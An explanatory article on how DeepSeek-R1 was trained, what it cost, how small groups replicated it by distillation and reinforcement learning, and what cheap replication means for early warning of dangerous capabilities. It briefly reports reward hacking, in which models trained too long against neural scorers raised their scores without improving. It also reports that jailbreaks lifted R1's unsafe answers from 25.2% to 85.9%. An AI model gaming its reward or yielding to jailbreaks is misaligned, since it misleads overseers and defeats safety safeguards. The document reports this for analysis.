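# Cheap replication of reasoning training after DeepSeek-R1, and what it does to early warning

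## Reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and tests for dangerous capabilities

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on mathematics. DeepSeek also published a description of the training and let anyone download the model. Within weeks, small groups were getting similar gains on much smaller models, spending between tens and thousands of dollars.

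That speed matters for AI safety because the largest developers test their new models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, and count on those tests to reveal trouble while there is still time to respond. A developer that doesn't run these tests won't provide that early warning.

### How a language model learns to reason

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) more accurately. The result is a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues text and does little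 else reliably. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same sort, since web pages contain both.

Post-training is everything that happens to a base model afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with example answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to replicate R1, write the quantity that this training minimises as

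L = −E[log π(c | q)]

where q is a question, c is the example answer with its worked steps, π(c | q) is the probability that the model assigns to producing exactly that answer, and E is the average over the dataset. The lower L is, the more closely the model imitates the examples. Imitation has an obvious weakness, which is that the model learns whatever the examples happen to contain. Guo and colleagues argue that solutions written by people are poor teaching material for reasoning because people tend to leave out the checking and the second thoughts.

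Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For chatbots, the score had usually come from a second model that predicts which reply a person would prefer. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, and for a coding problem it can run the model's code against test cases. Training on scores of this kind is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). R1's training relied mainly on RLVR but also included rounds of SFT.

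The intermediate text that a reasoning model writes is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. If it answers at once, it might plausibly output 47, which is the count of numbers divisible by at least one of the two. With a trace, it might reach the correct answer, 41, by writing: "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90) are on both lists, so subtracting 6 leaves 47. But that still counts each of the six once, and the question excludes them, so subtracting 6 again leaves 41."

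Traces help partly because a longer trace gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next token. Users had been exploiting this since 2022 by adding "Let's think step by step" to their questions, which improved answers without any extra training. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the software developer Simon Willison, describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. Reasoning training makes long traces, with checks and changes of approach, the model's normal way of responding.

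### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. On a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning during training and with more time spent on the trace when answering. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day and the full model in December.

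OpenAI disclosed little about its method beyond the words "reinforcement learning", and it released no algorithm or dataset that an outsider could have worked from. It also hid the raw traces and showed users a summary instead. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage, and the wish to keep the traces unaltered so that it could monitor them.

The commercial reason is distillation, which means using SFT to train a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. A rival who could read o1's traces in bulk could have trained on them.

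DeepSeek did nearly the opposite. On 20 January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, with a paper that named the training algorithm and described how the reward worked. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own machines and train it further, and no one can recall the copies. Its reasoning traces are also fully visible, so whoever runs it can collect as many as they can pay to generate. DeepSeek had itself distilled R1 into six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and released those too.

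The January release still had large gaps. It included code for running R1 but neither the training code nor the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that DeepSeek kept back the detailed training settings, and they trace the wave of replication studies to these omissions: other groups had a outline that evidently worked and had to fill in the rest. (A later revision of DeepSeek's paper announces a release of the SFT and reinforcement learning data, with a placeholder where the address should be.)

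Most of the work that followed DeepSeek-R1 was replication only in a loose sense. It aimed to produce the same kind of improvement in reasoning, usually on a much smaller model, and hardly anyone tried to rebuild the full model with its 671 billion parameters. The evidence for success was usually a score on one of a few public tests.

### AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond

Three tests recur throughout the replication work.

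AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. Each exam has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two exams a year, so "AIME 2024" normally means 30 questions. Guo and colleagues report that human entrants averaged 6.2 out of 15 on the 2025 exam.

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems, at five levels of difficulty, from a larger collection of competition mathematics called MATH. It is much easier than AIME. In September 2024, OpenAI said that leading models already did so well on MATH that it was no longer useful for telling them apart.

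GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to take the test, and o1 beat them, though OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

The table gives the scores from DeepSeek's paper, in per cent. The o1 figures come from OpenAI's reports, because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

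| Test | Questions | GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base model as R1, so the gap between their columns roughly shows what the reasoning training added. The gap is about 40 points on AIME and much smaller on MATH-500, where V3 had little room to improve.

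All these scores are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. A model's answers vary between attempts, so Guo and colleagues ran every AIME and GPQA question 64 times and averaged the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and it can only rise as k grows. Developers also report scores for the most common answer among many attempts. In OpenAI's announcement, o1's score on AIME 2024 rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a separate scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a gap of two or three points between models means very little.

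These were the standard tests in 2025. Frontier models have since become far too capable for these tests to measure well, and OpenAI now lists o1 as deprecated. The tests are still useful for a small model in a replication study, because the aim there is to measure how much the training changed the model.

### Frontier assessments and early warning

AIME scores don't directly measure how dangerous a model is. Developers instead use structured tests, here called frontier assessments, of whether a model has capabilities that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The main concerns are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The least demanding kind of assessment takes days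 and compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A more demanding kind tests a bottleneck skill, one whose scarcity now holds attackers back, such as troubleshooting laboratory work in virology. The most realistic kind simulates a threat by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares their success rates.

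Frontier assessments measure what a model can do, while the safety report in the later revision of DeepSeek's paper mostly measures what R1 will agree to do. Guo and colleagues put 1,120 sensitive questions to R1, first as written and then with jailbreaks, instructions that try to talk a model out of refusing. Without DeepSeek's external filter, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%. People who download the weights do not get the filter, which makes the result more important, but it does not show whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon. To measure ability, some developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse and put effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or light extra training.

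Early warning means using such tests to detect a dangerous capability soon enough to act before it is widely available. The developer writes down in advance a capability threshold that it would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as a model being able to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological weapon. During training, it monitors indicators that are easy to measure, such as GPQA scores, and investigates further if they jump. It then tests the finished model against the threshold. If the model reaches or comes close to the threshold, the developer can add safeguards, tighten security around the weights, restrict access or stop. OpenAI followed this type of procedure with o1, testing the model under its own safety framework before release and rating o1-preview a "medium" risk for weapons of the kinds just listed.

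Because full assessments are expensive, the Frontier Model Forum reports, developers typically skip them for models they expect to stay well below the frontier. Some also exempt training runs below a set amount of computation, unless the model is specialised in something like biological sequences. This is sensible as long as dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest and most expensive models. In the same document, the Forum cautions, in terms that fit R1 rather well, that new abilities such as extended reasoning may need separate assessment even in a model that looks weaker on the usual benchmarks, and that outside users keep finding ways to get more out of a model in the months after its release.

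This arrangement depends on whoever first reaches a dangerous capability looking for it, and still having the model under control when they find it. A small model is not a threat just because it has become good at AIME problems. But the method that improved it is public and works on models that anyone can download. A developer with a larger model and no testing team can use it too, often without any legal duty to test. It is unclear how much warning is left when a large gain in capability is cheap and first appears at a developer who is not looking for danger.

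## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and what it cost

DeepSeek made two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. It then trained R1 by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, starting with examples it had prepared from R1-Zero's solutions.

### R1-Zero

For each training question, DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. DeepSeek gave the model no advice on how to reason and no worked solutions to imitate. A program scored the model's attempts by giving equal weight to an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward was the usual RLVR check of the final answer or the code, and the format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside its tags.

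The supplement to the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in Nature in September 2025, describes the training questions. The reasoning questions included about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also chose not to score the reasoning with a second neural network because, in its experience, long training against such a scorer leads to reward hacking, where the model finds outputs that score well without being good.

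Training ran for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% by majority vote among 16 attempts. Most of the improvement was on hard problems. On the easier levels of the MATH collection, R1-Zero reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

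The traces grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. They also contained more checking. DeepSeek counted how often ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared, and found five to seven times as many uses by the end of training. "Wait" was rare early in training and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and treats it as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning. The word counts are weak evidence for that, because longer traces contain more of almost every word. Some of the sudden change may also come from a new length limit. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after which both accuracy and length jumped. The rise in accuracy over the whole run is much harder to attribute to these effects.

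R1-Zero's post-training used no worked examples, but its base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning as picking the best of the solutions the base model could already produce. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), a newsletter article published the day after R1's release, suggests that the method would fail on older base models whose pretraining text contained no instructions and answers.

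### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek turned the scores into changes to the model with an algorithm from its own earlier work, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). "Policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever is learning to act, which here is the language model. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ { min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ } ]

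where

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) − log[ π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_θ(oᵢ | q) ] − 1

The symbols have the following meanings:

- q is a question, and o₁ to o_G are the G attempts at it, which form the "group" in the algorithm's name. DeepSeek used G = 16. The sum Σᵢ divided by G is the average over the group, and E is the average over questions and over the attempts that the model happens to write.
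- π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters, assigns to writing attempt oᵢ. π_old is the same probability under the slightly older version of the model that actually wrote the attempts.
- ρᵢ is the ratio of those two probabilities. It starts at 1 and rises as training makes the attempt more likely.
- rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Aᵢ is its advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average (mean), in units of the group's standard deviation (std).
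- clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is ρᵢ held within a range whose width depends on ε. Together with min, which takes the smaller of two values, it removes any benefit from making a good attempt still more likely, or a bad one still less likely, once ρᵢ has left that range.
- π_ref is the probability under a reference model, an earlier copy of the same model. Dᵢ estimates how far the current model has moved away from that copy. It is zero when the two assign the attempt the same probability and positive otherwise.
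- β is the weight of this penalty. DeepSeek set it to 0.001.

The old and current versions of the model differ because DeepSeek generated attempts 8,192 at a time, then split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model after each batch. From the second batch on, ρᵢ corrects for the slight difference between the current model and the one that generated the attempts. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point.

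For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which permits ratios from −9 to 11. The lower limit never applied, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, and the upper limit mattered only once an attempt had become eleven times as likely. DeepSeek reports that a smaller ε stopped many tokens from contributing to training and that a larger one risked making training unstable.

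The advantage is the most important part of the calculation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the earlier counting problem, whose answer is 41, and two of them are correct. All eight have the right format, so they get the same format reward, which therefore doesn't affect the advantage. The accuracy reward is 1 for each of the two correct attempts and 0 for each of the other six.

- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
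- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
- Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, with three times as much weight on each correct attempt as on each wrong one. If only one attempt in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes count for more. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so when a muddled trace leads to a correct answer, training makes every step of that trace more likely. The method depends on muddled traces failing more often than sound ones over millions of attempts.

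Suppose that all eight attempts are correct. Every reward is 1, and so is the mean, so every rᵢ − mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Software normally avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The same happens if all eight attempts are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), gives a general way to see why the model learns nothing from such a problem. It writes SFT and reinforcement learning in a common form, where a single number, the gradient coefficient, determines the direction and size of the push on each token. In SFT that number is always 1, so the model moves towards every token of every example. In GRPO it depends on the advantage, so when the advantage is zero there is no push, and only the weak pull towards the reference model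 remains.

So the model has to be able to solve the training problems some of the time. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer about 85% of the time, and the computation spent on those groups is mostly wasted. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that studies trends in AI, concludes that reinforcement learning works much better on a base model that is already good, because the rewards are less sparse at the start. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gain on AIME and became repetitive as their responses grew longer, but the method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Size isn't the only factor, since DeepSeek also got a clear gain from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

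GRPO also takes fewer computing resources to run than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most developers had used. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and its task is especially difficult for long traces, where the language model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less memory and less tuning, which matters a lot to a small team with few GPUs.

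### The stages of R1

R1-Zero was good at problems with checkable answers, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems. The table gives the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports after each stage. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate models. Codeforces is a programming-contest site with chess-like ratings, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and ArenaHard uses another model to judge the quality of general answers.

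| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on cold-start examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
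| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

**Cold start.** DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning problems, had R1-Zero solve each one several times, and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and trained it on these examples with SFT. It says the motive was mainly product design, because users prefer a trace that reads like someone thinking in the first person, but it concedes that users may trust this style more than they should. The resulting model, Dev1, scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero but up from 15.6% for V3-Base. Imitating a few thousand examples had closed most of the gap between V3-Base and R1-Zero.

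**Reasoning reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero procedure on Dev1 and added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. When it trained a small model without this reward, the model's traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, the small model's maths scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because it made the traces more readable.

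**Rejection sampling and SFT.** Rejection sampling means generating several answers to each question and keeping only the good ones. DeepSeek did this with the model from the previous stage and collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples. For questions that a simple program could not mark, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, many of them from V3's own training data. It then went back to V3-Base once more and trained it by SFT on the whole set. (DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to make its small distilled models.)

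The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME, about the same as R1-Zero. Its reasoning training consisted entirely of imitating text that an earlier model had written, and it received no reinforcement learning of its own. Epoch AI observed at the time that a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces can make a base model a competent reasoner.

**Second reinforcement learning stage.** The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and mixed checkable problems with general requests. For the general requests, DeepSeek used two neural scorers, one trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness and the other trained on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe, to judge safety. It used them only in the final 400 steps because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems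 fell. The ArenaHard score rose by nearly 17 points in this stage, its largest gain since the cold start. DeepSeek calls the gains in maths and code marginal, which is true of AIME, but the Codeforces rating rose by nearly 300 points.

R1-Zero has the highest GPQA Diamond score in the table. The later training stages made R1 much more useful as a product but added little to its performance on hard maths and science questions, so a developer that only wants those abilities can skip them.

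### The price of the last run and the full cost

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of training R1 in the Nature supplement, not in January 2025. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, the Nvidia chip it used. Epoch AI worked out a comparable figure for V3-Base from DeepSeek's technical report, based on about 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens of text and 14.8 trillion tokens in total.

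| Work | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total for reasoning training | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Pretraining V3-Base (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2,660,000 | $5.3 million |

Reasoning training thus cost between 5 and 6% as much as pretraining the base model. Epoch AI found no evidence for some commentators' suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its costs. It estimated that training V3-Base took about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed. This rate is ordinary, and if anything it suggests that the run was expensive for the amount of computation.

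Before the disclosure, Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training cost about $1 million. It assumed 65,536 attempts per step, but the real number was 512. Given an error that large, one would expect the real cost to be far below a third of the estimate. The likely reason it wasn't that low is that reinforcement learning used the chips much less efficiently than pretraining did, since the model has to write out long traces one token at a time.

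The figure of $294,000 is a last-run cost. It covers GPU time for the training runs that led directly to the released model, and it is a real number that answers a narrow question. The full cost also includes everything that those runs depended on:

- *The base model.* V3-Base accounts for most of the known bill. R1's training also made use of DeepSeek-V3, the finished chat model, which rewrote examples, marked answers and supplied part of the SFT data.
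- *Failed and preliminary runs.* DeepSeek first tested its approach on a model of about 30 billion parameters, using different chips. It also tried the smaller models that did not improve, a scorer for individual reasoning steps, and a search method similar to the one in the Go program AlphaGo. None of this is in the table.
- *People.* The paper names 18 core contributors and a much longer list of others, and the examples needed human annotators.
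- *A teacher, where there is one.* A group that trains a small model on R1's outputs pays to generate those outputs, at most. It does not pay for training R1.

Press coverage often failed to distinguish between these figures. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, gives $300,000 as the cost of making R1. The article adds about $6 million for the base model, then compares the total with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. That comparison still leaves out research, staff and failed experiments.

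A company that wants to build a model like R1 from nothing has to pay the full cost, which few can afford, but a group that can download a strong base model pays only for the last run. Each open release also lowers that cost for whoever comes next. R1-Zero accounted for more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's $294,000, and its main use in R1's training was to supply the cold-start examples. Interconnects pointed out the day after the release that most researchers could skip this step, because R1 itself was now the easiest source of such examples.

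### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. If so, R1's low price depended on a model that OpenAI had paid to develop. Whether they were right also affects how far a company can slow its followers by guarding its outputs. Hiding reasoning traces is a strong defence if copying an existing reasoning model is the only cheap way to build one, but a much weaker defence if reinforcement learning alone is enough.

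DeepSeek's researchers answered the charge during Nature's peer review, telling the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. They acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from the web, including any AI-written text there. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek states that the pretraining data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining.

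Two dates support DeepSeek on the narrower point about reasoning. The supplement gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and OpenAI released o1 that September. If the cutoff is right, the OpenAI text in the pretraining data came from ordinary chat models and contained none of o1's reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's raw traces, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them from the public service, though it could have collected o1's answers and summaries.

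The other argument comes from replication. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, told the magazine that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but other laboratories' results with the recipe suggested to him that it was good enough to work without them. DeepSeek ran its own test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model that another developer released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on the 2025 exam. The developer's own chat version scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

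Qwen2-Math-7B cannot have learned from o1's reasoning, so the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a large gain without it. But its score of 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, and a model from August 2024 may still have been trained on plenty of text by earlier OpenAI models. More importantly, a replication can show that the recipe works but not whether the allegation about DeepSeek is true. Only the training data could settle that, and DeepSeek did not publish it with the Nature paper. A critic writing on Springer Nature Communities, a site run by Nature's publisher, complains that the paper's main text describes the data in a single sentence.

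Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That seems fair for the reasoning examples. The rebuttal is weaker evidence about the general samples that R1 inherited from V3's training data, and some OpenAI text certainly reached the base model through the web. Still, nobody has shown that R1 needed OpenAI's reasoning traces, and the replications make it unlikely that a competent developer would need them.

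## Training small models on a stronger model's worked solutions

Many of the groups that tried to reproduce R1's gains in early 2025 started with distillation rather than reinforcement learning. They took a model someone else had released and trained it on a stronger model's traces. R1's traces were open to everyone, so nobody had to copy from a closed model without permission.

### The procedure

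The projects that Zhang and colleagues survey mostly follow the same five steps:

1. Collect problems. The developer gathers questions with known answers, mostly in maths and programming, from existing datasets or the web. Many projects took theirs from the same large collection, NuminaMath, so their datasets overlap.
2. Sample traces. The teacher attempts each problem, often more than once.
3. Check the answers. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and the developer discards the attempts that fail. Where a program can't do this, another language model compares the answers.
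4. Filter for difficulty and variety. The developer removes near-duplicates and problems that an ordinary model already solves.
5. Fine-tune. The developer trains the student on the remaining traces with SFT, usually going over the whole set a few times.

Checking the teacher's answers takes care. When Bespoke Labs built its Bespoke-Stratos dataset, it kept 25% of the maths traces using a rule-based checker and 73% using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare the answers. Presumably the rule-based checker had rejected many right answers because of how the teacher wrote them. NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, a Berkeley team's account of a model it distilled just before R1 came out, reports a similar problem with code. The team's checker assumed that the solution was always in the last block of code, and on one set of problems it marked only about 25% of the teacher's answers as correct. After GPT-4o-mini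 rewrote the traces in a standard layout, the figure rose above 90%. Even a perfect checker of final answers would accept some traces that reach the right answer through a wrong step.

Filtering can greatly shrink a dataset. Light-R1 started with a million maths problems, had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt them, and kept about 76,000 that the model usually got wrong. Two other projects tried to use as few examples as possible: s1 cut 59,000 questions to 1,000, and LIMO cut tens of millions of problems to 817.

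The fine-tuning is routine. DeepSeek made two or three passes over its data, with traces of up to 32,768 tokens. Some starting models can't handle text that long without modification. Before Hugging Face trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on R1's traces, its engineers had to adjust how the model encodes the positions of tokens, according to the model's description, *OpenR1-Distill-7B*. Hugging Face also published the training command, which runs on a single machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip at the time.

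### What a trace adds to a bare answer

The SFT loss, L = −E[log π(c | q)], treats the example c as a single object, but a language model writes one token at a time. The probability of the whole example is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

L = −E[ Σₜ log π(cₜ | q, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁) ]

Here cₜ is the token at position t, which the student model predicts from the question and all earlier tokens. Each token of the example adds a term to the loss, and so gives the student a separate correction.

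One of the training examples printed in *DeepSeek-R1* shows what those terms contain. Positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number, and the answer is 12.

If the example contained only the answer, the loss would have one or two terms, and training could only make "12" more likely after this question, which the student could achieve by memorising it. In the trace, the teacher first treats the sum as the length of a path up a staircase, then switches to calculus and finds that Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). It writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and rechecks its steps. It then writes 289 as 1 × 289 to get n = 12, and substitutes 12 into the formula to confirm that the result is 145. The student trains on all of this text. It never has to jump from the question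 to the answer, because each token follows from the text before it. Many of the same methods will also work on other problems.

The terms also vary widely in size. Suppose the student would normally carry on after reaching the formula, and gives the word "Wait" a probability of 1%. That token adds −log(0.01) = 4.6 to the loss, while a token the student predicts with 95% probability adds only 0.05. Training therefore has the strongest effect where the teacher does something the student would not have done, such as stopping to check. This may partly explain why a fairly small number of traces can change how a model responds.

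Distillation gives the student a full solution even to problems it could not have solved itself. Reinforcement learning gives far less information per attempt, and none about a problem the model never solves. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples average about 5,400 tokens each (6,100 for maths), or some 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating its SFT data at $10,000, which is little more than a cent per sample.

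### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek trained four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family on those samples, using only SFT. It expected adding reinforcement learning to help substantially, but left that to others because it wanted to show the effect of distillation alone.

On AIME 2024, the Qwen students scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. The Llama students scored 50.4% with 8 billion and 70.0% with 70 billion. GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, scored 16.0%. The intermediate model Dev2, which generated the traces, scored 74.0%, so the 32-billion-parameter student came within two points of a teacher about twenty times its size.

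The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on AIME but scored lower on GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%) and on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems (16.9% to 32.9%). The traces may have taught it how to work through competition maths without supplying the scientific knowledge that a model of that size has no room for. If so, a very small model's high AIME score is poor evidence of how well it would do on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge, including many of the dangerous ones.

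Hugging Face later tested all six models itself and published the results in *Open R1*, the repository for its attempt to reproduce R1. Five of the six AIME scores are 3 to 7 points lower than in DeepSeek's paper. (For the smaller Llama model, the repository gives DeepSeek's reported score as 41.7%, but the paper has 50.4%.) The MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond results are much closer. Hugging Face attributes the differences mainly to how many attempts each tester averaged, and they are small compared with the gains.

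DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well through reinforcement learning alone. It applied the R1-Zero recipe to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over 5 million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model built on the same base model. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%, and on GPQA Diamond 55.0% and 62.1%. The distilled model had needed only two or three passes over 800,000 prewritten samples.

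DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, and that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still do worse than distilled ones. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which is fair for a group that starts after the teacher's release. But DeepSeek also thought that surpassing existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its results fit this view, since none of the six students matched R1 on AIME. The experiment tested only one reinforcement learning recipe, and a better one might narrow the gap.

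### Sky-T1 and the projects that followed

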